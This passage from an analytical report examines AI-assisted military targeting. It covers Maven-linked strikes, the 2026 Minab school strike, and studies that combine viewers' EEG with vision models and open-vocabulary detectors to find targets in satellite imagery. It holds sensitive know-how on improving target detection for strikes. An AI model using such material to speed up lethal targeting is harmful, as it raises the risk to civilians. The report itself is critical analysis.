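Minimum deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase reflects the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The last row corresponds to about nine strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second. With so few strikes in the first period, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

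Any of several other changes at about the same time could have raised the number of deaths without Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

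Maven could also have contributed to civilian deaths even if every detection were correct. It was meant to find more targets faster, and more strikes under looser rules would probably kill more civilians. Shabibi acknowledges that it is close to impossible to gather enough cases to establish AI's role, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about a student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had been used in specific strikes.

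Shabibi's firmest conclusion is that no evidence supports advocates' claim that Maven reduced civilian harm. The counts are consistent with that conclusion, but the looser rules might have cancelled out a modest improvement, so the counts could not reveal one. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is "critical" to avoiding wars and to protecting civilians when wars happen. The published article contains no response from the Pentagon. US Africa Command had earlier disputed the scale of the harm. The Intercept (2020) reported that the command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia.

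During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from work. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

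The detector correctly identified a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was deciding that the people inside were hostile, and a higher detection score would not have prevented it. The case also shows how a better detector can lead to more harm, since nobody would have attacked the vehicle if it had gone unseen.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Central Command had planned the strike with coordinates based on outdated data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, which cites people briefed on a preliminary military investigation.

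The site had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the school building had been fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not linked to the targeting database. Sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were built into the Pentagon's own target-development platform.

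These accounts point to stale data and a failure to check it. None describes a vision model misclassifying a current image of the school as a barracks. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that newer images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that a reviewer with only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. With only that information, a careful analyst, a viewer in an EEG cap or a neural network would have had the same problem.

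AI may still have contributed through speed. Erfan summarises a September Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. They listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan's headline goes further by blaming AI alone. A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Even with many people working in parallel, that pace discourages them from stopping to ask when a building was last checked, and software that speeds up strike planning adds to the pressure.

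President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike and later said he would accept the Pentagon's findings. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released those findings, and Newsweek reported that they were still unreleased in late November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Until the findings are public, nobody outside the investigation can say how much each failure contributed.

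Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A program that compared old and new satellite images could have flagged the walls and the entrance at Minab, but someone would still have had to act on the flag, and officials had reportedly ignored earlier alerts.

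## 2022 to 2025: brain signals as a second opinion on hard images

In the comparisons of the 2010s, even simple vision programs scored higher than EEG alone. Researchers, many of them in China, have since turned to images that vision models often get wrong because the scene is dark, the target is camouflaged or there are few examples to learn from. They claim that EEG is worth adding for such images even when EEG alone performs worse than the vision model.

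Three studies compared a vision model, an EEG decoder and a combination of the two. *Dynamic probability integration for electroencephalography-based rapid serial visual presentation performance enhancement* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2022) had people look for vehicles at night. *Adaptive Modality Balanced Online Knowledge Distillation for Brain-Eye-Computer based Dim Object Detection* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024), from China's National University of Defense Technology, used drone pictures of model armoured vehicles. *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of camouflaged objects, such as animals among leaves.

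| | Cui and colleagues | Li and colleagues, session 1 | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Time each picture was on screen | 0.2 seconds | 3 to 4 seconds | 1 second |
| Share of pictures with a target | 25% | 40% | 12% |
| Measure | AUC | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
| Best EEG decoder alone | 0.818 | 0.825 | 76.8% |
| Vision model alone | 0.867 | 0.846 | 89.9% |
| Combination | 0.912 | 0.937 | 92.8% |

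The combination came out ahead each time, as it had for Manor and colleagues in 2016.

### Vehicles at night

In Cui and colleagues' experiment, nine viewers watched 1,500 pictures at five a second and pressed the space bar when they saw a vehicle. The detector was YOLOv3, a convolutional network from 2018, trained on 1,000 daytime and 1,000 night-time pictures of vehicles. Cui and colleagues reasoned that viewers' attention lapses, especially in the dark, leaving little or no P300 in the EEG, and that a detector could help in those cases because it does not tire.

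Their EEG decoder weighted the electrodes to make targets and non-targets differ as much as possible, compressed the signal over time and passed the result to a linear classifier. It reached an AUC of 0.818, while the two-step decoder from Sajda's group reached only about 0.66 on the same recordings. The choice of decoder mattered more here than in most earlier comparisons.

To combine the two sources they used Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of adding up evidence that allows part of it to remain uncommitted. Each source gives a probability p that the picture contains a target. Multiplying p by the source's hit rate gives its evidence for a target, t. Multiplying 1 − p by the share of non-targets it correctly rejects gives its evidence against, n. The remainder, u = 1 − t − n, counts as uncertain. The combined evidence for a target is then

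t_both = (t_1 · t_2 + t_1 · u_2 + u_1 · t_2) / (1 − t_1 · n_2 − n_1 · t_2)

The numerator adds up the cases in which both sources indicate a target, or one does and the other is uncertain. The denominator excludes cases in which the sources contradict each other. With the average hit and rejection rates from this experiment, an EEG probability of 0.6 and a detector probability of 0.7 give combined evidence of 0.59 for a target and 0.32 against, with 0.09 uncertain. Either source alone would have left about 0.25 uncertain.

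The detector and EEG together found 81% of the vehicles, with a false-alarm rate of 12%. The detector alone found 67%, with a false-alarm rate of 13%, and EEG alone found 72%, with a rate of 20%. Most of the benefit of adding EEG therefore came from finding vehicles that the detector had missed.

Results varied widely between viewers. For two of the nine, EEG alone had a higher AUC than the detector. For two others, combining EEG with the detector was worse than using the detector alone, and in one case the AUC fell from 0.916 to 0.905. Both of those viewers had EEG scores of about 0.75, among the lowest in the group. Because adding a weak viewer's EEG to a good detector can worsen the results, operators would need test data from each viewer to identify the weak ones.

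Cui and colleagues do not report how well the key presses did. In the 2017 experiment by Liu and colleagues, key presses improved a vision program's results more than EEG did, so the same may have been true here. The decoder used EEG from up to 0.6 seconds after each picture appeared, so part of what it detected may have been the hand movement, as in the EEGNet test.

### Why a weaker source can help

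A simple model shows how much to expect from a second source. Suppose that each source gives every picture a score, and that the scores of targets and non-targets follow two normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′, the same measure that Marathe and colleagues used for button presses. Subtracting a random non-target's score from a random target's gives another normal curve, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2, and the AUC is the share of that curve above zero:

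AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z.

Now add the two scores together with weights w_1 and w_2. The centres of the combined curves are w_1 · d_1 + w_2 · d_2 apart. If the two sources make independent errors, the standard deviation of the sum is √(w_1² + w_2²). The ratio of these two quantities is largest when each weight is proportional to that source's own d′, and it is then

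d′ = √(d_1² + d_2²)

This is always more than the larger of the two, so even a poor source helps if its errors are independent and it is weighted correctly.

In the night-time experiment, AUCs of 0.818 and 0.867 correspond to d′ values of 1.28 and 1.57. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined d′ of 2.03, or an AUC of about 0.924. Cui and colleagues reported 0.912, so their fusion achieved most of the predicted gain. When the formula is applied to each viewer separately, it predicts a higher AUC than the experiment produced for seven of the nine viewers.

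The shortfall may have occurred because the errors were not quite independent. For example, a faint car at the edge of the picture is hard for both a person and a detector to spot. A correlation of only about 0.13 between the two sets of errors would lower the prediction to 0.912. Imperfect weights could also have caused the shortfall, and the published averages are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

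Weights matter most when one source is much better than the other. *Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting* models a plain average of two sets of scores, assuming that both sources separate targets from non-targets by the same amount on average and differ only in their noise. If the better source has standard deviation σ_1 and the other has σ_2, the average has a variance of (σ_1² + σ_2²)/4, which is lower than the better source's variance only if σ_2² is less than three times σ_1². Cui's two sources were similar enough that a plain average would have given about 0.920, nearly as good as the result with the best weights.

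With a better detector, adding EEG can raise the AUC only slightly. If the vision model has an AUC of 0.99 and the EEG is still at 0.818, combining them with the best weights gives an AUC of about 0.994. This cuts the remaining ranking error by more than a third, from 0.010 to 0.006. A plain average would lower the AUC to about 0.955.

Removing a third of the error with EEG takes a lot of a person's time. Suppose the threshold is set so that one empty chip in a thousand raises a false alarm. In the earlier collection of 100,000 chips with 100 targets, and under the same assumptions, the vision model finds 58 targets and the combination finds 67. To get those nine extra targets from EEG, a person has to watch all the chips, which takes 2.8 hours. Lowering the vision model's threshold would also find 67 targets and would flag about 120 more empty chips, which an analyst could reject in two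 minutes. The exact figures are uncertain because real scores may not follow normal curves so far from the centre, but the difference in time is large enough to survive considerable error.

### Armoured vehicles in drone pictures

At the defence university, Li and colleagues designed a slower system for targets with few training examples. A program drew boxes around suspicious places in each picture. Ten students then searched the picture for three or four seconds, looking at each box for half a second, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Whenever a student's gaze rested on a box for more than 0.3 seconds, the system saved that patch of the picture with the EEG from the surrounding 1.2 seconds. This produced 13,405 pairs of patches and recordings, 29% of which contained targets.

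They trained a vision network, an EEG network and a third network that merged the two, all at the same time. Each network learned from the correct labels and also from the answers of the other two:

total error = error against the labels + α · (mismatch with one network) + β · (mismatch with the other)

The mismatch terms compare probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, so a network also learns how uncertain the others' predictions are for a patch. The training program adjusted α and β as it ran so that the faster-learning vision network did not dominate the EEG network.

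| Session 1 | AUC |
|---|---|
| EEG network, trained alone | 0.825 |
| EfficientNet vision network, trained alone | 0.788 |
| ResNet-50 vision network, trained alone | 0.846 |
| EEG network after joint training | 0.836 |
| EfficientNet after joint training | 0.885 |
| Combination | 0.937 |

The reported result for the combination is almost exactly the 0.939 that the formula predicts from the two jointly trained networks, and higher than the 0.917 it predicts from the best networks trained separately. This suggests that the EEG and vision networks made largely independent errors. It also means that much of the improvement over ResNet-50 came from better training of the vision network. After joint training, the vision network alone reached 0.885, and it can be used without anyone wearing an EEG cap.

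Accuracy improved much less than AUC, which covers every threshold. EfficientNet trained alone classified 84.0% of the patches correctly, and the combination classified 85.1%. At the threshold Li and colleagues used, adding a person, a cap and an eye tracker therefore corrected about one patch in 90. A triage system that ranks patches could benefit from the higher AUC, but one that only labels each patch yes or no would gain little.

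The test also put the vision networks at a disadvantage. To imitate real-world conditions, the experimenters added grainy noise to a third of the test pictures and black and white specks to another third, but left the training pictures clean. Each viewer's recordings served as test data in one round and as training data in the other nine, so the noise was almost certainly added after the viewing. If so, the EEG came from people who had looked at clean pictures, while the vision networks had to classify damaged copies. In the field, a noisy camera would affect both the pictures people view and the ones the networks classify.

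Another feature of the design may have favoured the vision networks. The students watched 16 sequences of 50 pictures, and the description suggests that everyone saw the same ones. If so, each test used a new viewer but not new pictures, and the networks had already trained on clean versions of the test patches. This problem would raise the networks' score and the earlier one would lower it, so the score of 0.846 is a poor guide to how well a vision model would do on new drone pictures.

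Li and colleagues also compared the whole system with manual search and an ordinary detector on 60 aerial pictures of vehicles. The F1 scores here are averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely a box must fit the object.

| | F1 score | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| People drawing boxes by hand | 72% | 17 minutes |
| Detector fine-tuned on 30 examples | 26% | 3 seconds |
| Program, eye tracker and EEG | 88% | 4 minutes |

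The combined system's viewers had an easier job than the manual searchers, which makes its apparent win less clear. The viewers only had to look at boxes the program had already drawn. The manual searchers had to find the vehicles and draw the boxes themselves, and a loosely drawn box counted against them. The experiment did not include the natural comparison, in which viewers see the same boxes for the same four seconds and click on the ones that contain a vehicle.

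### Sending only the uncertain images to a viewer

Fusion requires a person to view every picture. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this through deferral, in which the vision model made the decision on pictures it was confident about and the EEG decoder's answer replaced the model's on the rest.

Yang and colleagues started with 1,250 photographs of camouflaged objects and made 1,250 matching pictures of empty background. Their vision model, a Swin Transformer, compares patches of a picture with one another instead of relying only on small sliding filters. They kept the weights it had learned from ImageNet and trained only new final layers. It did better than two models designed for camouflage, which scored 72% and 79%, but those models outline objects and are poorly suited to deciding whether one is present.

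To measure uncertainty, they made one mildly altered copy of each picture and five strongly altered ones, with changes such as cropping, new colours or covered areas. They then checked whether the model gave consistent answers:

uncertainty = (1/5) Σ_j CE(p, q_j), where CE(p, q) = −Σ_i p_i · log q_i

Here p is the model's set of probabilities for the mild copy, and q_j is its set for strong copy j. If the model gives "target" a probability of 0.9 on both copies, the term is 0.33. If the probability drops to 0.3 on the strong copy, the term rises to 1.12. Comparing the copies is a better safeguard than relying on the model's confidence score, which misled users of the Air Force's missile detector, but it can fail if the model gives the same wrong answer on every copy.

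The measure worked well on 224 validation pictures. The model made no mistakes on the fifth with the lowest uncertainty. On the 45 with the highest uncertainty, it made 21 of its 30 errors and was right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

The benefit of deferral depends on how much better the viewer is than the machine on the deferred pictures. If a share f of the pictures goes to the viewer, then

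gain = f × (accuracy of EEG on those pictures − accuracy of the machine on them)

Deferring the least certain fifth of the pictures to the EEG decoder raised balanced accuracy from 89.9% to 92.8%. Half the pictures contained targets, so balanced accuracy is nearly the same as plain accuracy. Dividing the 2.9-point gain by 0.2 shows that the decoder was about 14.5 points more accurate than the machine on the deferred pictures. If the machine was right on 53% of them, the decoder was right on about 68%. However, the 53% comes from the validation pictures and the gain from the test pictures. If the machine's accuracy on the deferred test pictures was higher than 53%, the decoder's was higher than 68% by the same amount.

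An accuracy of 68% would be below the EEG decoder's overall average of 76.8%, so the pictures that were hard for the machine seem to have been harder than usual for the viewers too. EEG was still useful on these pictures because the machine's accuracy on them was close to chance.

The same calculation for each further tenth of the pictures shows why more deferral made things worse.

| Share sent to the viewer | Balanced accuracy | EEG compared with the machine on the tenth just added |
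|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | |
| 10% | 92.1% | 22 points better |
| 20% | 92.8% | 7 points better |
| 30% | 92.3% | 5 to 6 points worse |
| 40% | 90.4% | 18 points worse |

Beyond the first fifth, the system replaced good answers with worse ones. At 40%, it scored lower with at least two of the eight viewers than the machine did alone. For the best viewer, the best share was 30%, which gave a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Yang and colleagues picked 20% by looking at the test results, so the 92.8% figure is slightly optimistic. In a real system, someone would have to choose the share beforehand, ideally for each viewer.

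Deferral also left uncorrected some errors that people could easily have fixed. On the validation pictures where the model was more confident, all nine of its errors were false alarms, and Yang and colleagues observed that people could easily see that such pictures were empty. The camouflaged objects that the model missed were hard for people to see as well. The pictures on which the model is least certain are therefore not necessarily the ones where a person would help most.

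### Time to press a key

When each picture stays on screen for one to four seconds, people usually press a button before the picture changes, so it is clear which picture caused the press. The main argument for using EEG instead of a button had been that nobody can tell this in a fast stream, and it does not apply at these slower speeds. Yang's viewers did not press anything, and Li's results include no scores for presses or clicks.

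Yang's design also spent time on pictures that needed no decision, because the P300 depends on targets being rare. Yang and colleagues put at least three pictures known to be empty between deferred ones. Deferring a fifth of the 250 test pictures gives 50, and the empty pictures bring the stream to about 200, or 200 seconds. In that time, someone could look directly at each of the 50 for four seconds and press a key to answer. If that person were right 90% of the time, the formula for deferral gives an overall score of about 97%, compared with 92.8% with EEG. The 90% is only an assumption, and some of these objects are hard to see at any speed, but EEG would do as well only if the person were right no more than 68% of the time.

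In a large search, deferring images at this pace would take longer than flashing the entire collection at ten a second. With 100,000 chips, showing the deferred fifth at one a second would take 5.6 hours, even without padding, while flashing all of them would take 2.8 hours.

Targets were also far more common in these experiments than in a search of open country. Cui's combination had a hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 12%. Because a quarter of the pictures contained vehicles, about 69% of the pictures it flagged would be correct. At one target per thousand pictures, as in the earlier worked example, the figure would fall below 1%. Frequent targets are also a drawback for EEG, and Li's 40% is four times the share that researchers usually recommend for producing a P300.

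Fast displays with fewer targets remain practical. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring EEG and Eye Movement Fusion for Multi-Class Target RSVP-BCI*, showed 43 people satellite and aerial pictures at ten a second, and 6% of the pictures contained targets. The viewers looked for two kinds of target at once, such as harbours and car parks, and the system used their EEG and eye movements to classify which kind they had seen. The study did not include a vision model, either for comparison or in combination with the viewers' signals.

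### Several viewers at once

Recording several people as they look at the same pictures can also strengthen the EEG signal. If n viewers are equally good and make independent errors, the formula for combining sources gives a d′ √n times that of a single viewer. Si, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Group-member selection for RSVP-based collaborative brain-computer interfaces*, tested this approach on Zheng and colleagues' street-scene recordings of 14 people viewing ten pictures a second. They averaged the viewers' EEG before decoding it.

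| Viewers combined | AUC, first day | AUC, second day |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.868 | 0.899 |
| Two, chosen at random | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Two, chosen for their signals | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| All 14 | 0.985 | 0.995 |

These results are among the best for EEG triage. On the second day, the group of 14 missed about one target in 112 and raised about one false alarm in 2,688 empty pictures. Few single viewers come close to that false-alarm rate.

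Still, by the formula, the group of 14 improved on a single viewer only about as much as four independent viewers would. People tend to miss the same small or half-hidden figures, and adding viewers cannot correct an error they all make. Averaging the recordings may also have lost some information, because the P300 arrives at slightly different times in different people. *Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting* reports that earlier studies usually got better results by decoding each viewer separately and then combining the scores.

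Choosing viewers carefully was almost as effective as adding more. Si and colleagues scored each possible partner on the strength of their target response and on how closely it resembled the first viewer's. On the first day, this method picked the same partners as choosing the person with the best individual score. Much of the benefit of a well-chosen pair may therefore come from including an unusually good viewer.

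The decoders were also less accurate across days. When Si and colleagues trained them on one day's data and tested them on the other's, single viewers averaged an AUC of 0.76 to 0.78, while the full group reached 0.94 to 0.98. Using a large group could therefore reduce the need for daily calibration, but it would require 14 people.

Pooling signals from several viewers can add a rough location, which the P300 does not provide. *Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting* describes an experiment in which people looked for aeroplanes in pictures of London. A decoder used a different brain response, strongest on the side of the head opposite the target, to distinguish targets on the left from those on the right. At six pictures a second, the typical AUC was 0.77 for one viewer and 0.98 for ten. An object detector gives a much more exact location as part of its normal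 output.

Total viewing time grows with every viewer. Fourteen people who each see a picture for a tenth of a second spend 1.4 seconds between them. One person could spend those 1.4 seconds looking at the picture properly, and Si and colleagues did not compare the group with such a person or with a vision model. People in street scenes are also a target for which detectors have plenty of training examples.

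### No test with a current vision model

The three fusion studies used old or restricted vision models. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, ResNet-50 from 2015 and EfficientNet from 2019. The Swin Transformer is from 2021, but Yang and colleagues kept most of its weights fixed, so it could not adapt its basic features to camouflage. Retraining the entire network, or starting from a stronger one, might have removed some of the errors that EEG corrected. The studies, with eight to ten viewers each, show that EEG can improve these models on these pictures.

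No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined EEG with a current vision model to find targets in images, so it is unclear whether adding EEG would help. A better model leaves fewer errors to correct. The remaining errors might be easy for people to notice, like the confident false alarms in Yang's study, or they might be targets that nobody can see in the time available.

A study from a different field shows how to run a more informative test. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied people working alongside robots. For each event, they compared the squared error of a prediction made without EEG with that of a prediction made with it:

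gain = (p_without − y)² − (p_with − y)²

Here y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the event happened and the predicted probability without EEG was 0.6. If EEG raises it to 0.8, the gain is 0.12, and if EEG lowers it to 0.4, the gain is −0.20. EEG improved predictions on average but made some worse, so Yu and colleagues trained another program to estimate the gain beforehand, so that the system would use EEG only where it was likely to help. This estimate is a better guide to when to defer than the machine's uncertainty, because it also accounts for how reliable the EEG is.

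They also repeated the predictions with shuffled EEG, pairing each event with another event's recording. If shuffled EEG had helped as much as matched EEG, the improvement would have come from the larger model or its training rather than from the brain signal. Matched EEG did better on all three of their datasets. The three image studies report no such control. It would have been particularly useful for Li's system, because joint training improved the vision network by itself.

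The program that estimated the gain was useful but unreliable. Its AUC for telling helpful from unhelpful EEG ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across the three datasets, so it would still sometimes accept EEG that made a prediction worse.

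## 2023 to 2026: vision models that find objects they were not trained on

The strongest remaining argument for brain signals was generality. An analyst can ask a viewer in one sentence to look for fuel depots instead of missile sites, and the new target will then evoke the viewer's P300. A detector like the one used to search China for missile sites would need new labelled examples and more training. Zheng and colleagues argued in 2020 that computer vision used large amounts of imagery, training time and computing power but still generalised poorly, whereas people recognise all kinds of objects despite changes in scale, lighting and background.

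This argument is stronger for a person who has time to look than for a system that decodes brain signals from a brief glance. Zheng and colleagues trained each viewer's decoder on 1,400 pictures, 56 of them known targets, so their system needed labelled examples too. A decoder can be trained on one kind of target and used to find another, but the one that Li, Wei and colleagues tested this way still made many errors. Professional baggage screeners also struggled to find a weapon whose appearance varied in a fast stream of images.

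Vision models have become much easier to redirect to new kinds of objects. In open-vocabulary detection, a user names an object or marks an example of it, and the model finds other instances without having been trained on that category.

### Words and pictures in one space

Many of these models use an idea that OpenAI's CLIP made popular in 2021. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. The similarity s of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. During training, the program takes a batch of pictures with their captions and calculates an error for each picture u_i and its own caption v_i:

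L_i = −log [ exp(s(u_i, v_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s(u_i, v_j)/τ) ]

This is the error formula of an ordinary classifier, with the captions in the batch in place of fixed categories. The constant τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. If a picture has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 to each of the other two in the batch, and τ is 0.05, the correct caption gets a probability of 0.79. The program also does the same calculation for each caption, comparing it with all the pictures in the batch. After training on many batches, the program produces similar lists of numbers for pictures of tankers and the word "tanker".

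The program can then search for a new category without new training. The text network turns "oil tanker" into numbers, and the program finds the parts of an image whose numbers are closest to those. A picture of a tanker can replace the words because its numbers lie in the same space.

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, presented a Meta model that outlines every object matching a short phrase, a marked example or both. The model encodes the image, combines the result with the encoded prompt and proposes a set of boxes. A separate part estimates whether the object is in the image at all:

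score of a box = P(object is present) × P(box matches, if the object is present)

If the presence probability is 0.01, a box with a match probability of 0.8 scores only 0.008. The presence probability is also useful for triage because it is one number per chip, like the output of an EEG decoder. An experimenter could rank the chips by it and compare its AUC directly with the decoder's.

Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3 on 5.2 million images and 4 million different phrases. They included many phrases for things that were not in the picture, which matters for searches where nearly every chip is empty. In a shorter training run, adding 30 such phrases per image raised the correlation between the model's yes-or-no predictions and the truth from 0.44 to 0.68.

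They also estimated how well people did on the same test, which was not about satellite imagery.

| | SAM 3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the object is present (correlation, 1 is perfect) | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Outlining the objects that are present (F1) | 66% | 77% |
| Combined score | 54 | 73 |

The human scores in the table come from annotators working carefully, so the table does not show how SAM 3 would compare with a system that decodes brain signals from a person glancing at an image. The annotators fell short of a perfect score partly because many of the phrases are ambiguous.

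SAM 3 was much weaker in specialist fields. On a benchmark of 100 specialist collections, its average precision by the strict standard was 15.2% given only the category names, and 36.5% after fine-tuning on ten examples. It also accepts only short phrases, while a human viewer can follow a full sentence. Carion and colleagues handled longer descriptions by having a language model choose phrases for SAM 3, check the resulting outlines and try again. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model, the outlines overlapped the correct ones by 74% on average, against 61% for the best earlier system.

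### Naming a target seen from above

In *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, Dabaja and Celik (2026) tested SAM 3 on DIOR, a collection of aerial and satellite images with 20 categories, without training the model further. They prompted it with either a category's name or a box around one real example in the same image. The scores are average precision by the loose standard.

| Category | Name only | One marked example |
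|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 91% | 96% |
| Stadium | 56% | 96% |
| Storage tank | 38% | 73% |
| Vehicle | 32% | 58% |
| Ship | 22% | 77% |
| Golf course | 0% | 94% |
| Airport | 0% | 99% |
| Average of all 20 categories | 17% | 81% |

Prompted with a single word, SAM 3 now detects aeroplanes, the target in several EEG experiments, with most of the accuracy of a trained detector. It did much worse on the kinds of target in the peninsula search by Mathan and colleagues. Given only the name, it found practically no golf courses and did poorly on storage tanks and ships. Average precision is not comparable with the viewers' results, but the model scored zero on golf courses, so people could almost certainly follow an instruction that it could not.

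Dabaja and Celik suggest that the model learned words mostly from pictures taken at ground level, where a school has windows and a front entrance. From above, a school looks like a set of flat roofs. In another test, SAM 3 had to choose among 30 types of scene, and it correctly labelled none of 300 overhead pictures of schools. The explanation remains a hypothesis because Dabaja and Celik did not examine the model's internal workings.

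The wording of the prompts may also have lowered the scores. Dabaja and Celik took their prompts from DIOR's class names, which include "golf field" for a golf course. In *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision–Language Models*, Welsh, Putane and Shikhman (2026) found that prompts describing the shape and position of spacecraft parts improved results by up to 82% over short names.

The scores with a marked example are inflated for a different reason, which is that they include the object the experimenters marked. An image usually contains only one airport or golf course, so on those categories the model was mostly redrawing a box it had already received. Ships and vehicles often appear in groups, so the rise from 22% to 77% for ships is better evidence that an example helps.

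Even that result does not transfer easily to a search. Dabaja and Celik used examples only in images that contained the category, so this part of the test could not produce false alarms on empty images. In triage, an analyst cannot mark a ship in an image before finding one there, so the example would have to come from another image. Dabaja and Celik did not test this.

More training on overhead images can reduce the problem with words. Dabaja and Celik cite scores for two versions of CLIP, equal in size, on the same 30 types of scene. The standard version was right 66% of the time, and the one trained on captioned overhead images was right 91% of the time. *VISO* describes a detector that learned from 3.4 million pairs of image regions and text, and reports a 34.1% improvement in average precision over earlier vision-language models on categories it was not specifically trained to find.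 *SegEarth-OV3* (2025) reports promising results for SAM 3 on 20 image collections it was not trained on, where the task is to label every pixel, for instance as road or building. These gains are mostly for things that appear often in captioned images, and a new type of military installation would appear in few or none.

None of these overhead tests gives a score for people on the same images.

### Learning from unlabelled satellite images

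Satellite images are plentiful, but few have captions. In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns from images alone by solving a task whose answer is already in the image.

Some methods hide parts of a picture and train the network to fill them in. The DINO family of methods uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. *SatDINO* (2025) applies it to satellite images with large crops covering 25% to 100% of a picture and small crops covering 5% to 25%. The teacher processes only large crops, and the student has to match its output from other crops of the same picture, including the small ones:

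L = −Σ_k t_k · log s_k

Here t_k and s_k are the teacher's and student's probabilities for output k. The outputs do not correspond to named categories. Gradient descent updates only the student, and the teacher's weights are a slowly changing running average of the student's. An extra adjustment stops both networks from producing the same output for every picture. The student has to learn that piers, ships and cranes appear together to predict the output for a whole harbour from a crop of one pier. *SatDINO* scored higher on most image collections than a method that fills in hidden parts of images.

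*DINOv3* (2025) did this on a far larger scale, with a network of 7 billion weights and 493 million satellite pictures. Each picture covers about 0.09 square kilometres, the same area as one of Mathan's chips. Showing all the pictures to a viewer at ten a second without a break would take more than a year and a half.

According to *DINO Soars* (2026), the version of DINOv3 pretrained on web images beat the version pretrained on satellite images on GEO-Bench, a set of Earth-observation tests. The web version also beat models designed for satellite data, although it used only colour images and they used every available band of light. The variety of the training images may therefore matter more than whether they show the ground from above.

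A pretrained network provides a good description of each chip, so a small classifier needs fewer labelled examples to recognise a missile site. The network cannot identify one by itself. An analyst with one picture of a target could also rank chips by how closely their descriptions match that of the picture. Sajda's group did something similar in 2010, using much simpler measurements of appearance to spread EEG labels between chips that looked alike.

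### Tiny objects, counting and unfamiliar sensors

SAM 3 did worse on small objects than on large ones with every type of prompt Dabaja and Celik tried. When they gave it both a name and an example, and removed any detections of absent categories, its strict average precision was 81% for large objects and 40% for small ones. With names alone, the figures were 19% and 5%.

Some objects are too small to identify with confidence. Vargas Poulsen (2026), in *Ask Global Fishing Watch*, explains that boats 5 to 10 metres long cover only a few pixels in satellite images with three-metre resolution. A detector easily confuses them with glint, whitecaps or another boat's wake. A person in an EEG cap would see the same few pixels for only a tenth of a second.

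Models can now count objects in ordinary photographs fairly reliably. SAM 3 gave the right number on 94% of the pictures in one test and 86% in another. Overhead images are harder because the objects are smaller and closer together. *OmniEarth* (2026) tested 19 vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, on 28 tasks that included counting and locating objects. The models had persistent weaknesses in fine detail and robustness. Stronger models have come out since, so these results may understate what the best ones can do.

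DINOv3's satellite version was trained only on colour images. A radar image shows how surfaces reflect radio waves, so a vehicle's edges and shadows look different. The high scores on colour images are therefore weak evidence of performance on radar or infrared images. People also need training to read radar images, and a viewer who cannot recognise the target will not produce a useful P300.

### The cost of a new target

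Zheng's calibration needed only 140 seconds of viewing to record the EEG, though fitting a 62-channel cap and resting would add to that. A viewer with a working decoder can switch targets after a short briefing. The search itself takes more of the viewer's time, because the viewer has to watch every chip.

SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor. The earlier collection of 100,000 chips would take roughly the following times.

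| | EEG triage | Text prompt | Ten labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing for a new target | Brief the viewer, and recalibrate if necessary | Write a phrase | Find and label the examples, then fine-tune |
| First search | 2.8 hours of viewing | 50 minutes of computing | 50 minutes of computing |
| Same search on new images | 2.8 more hours of viewing | 50 more minutes of computing | 50 more minutes of computing |

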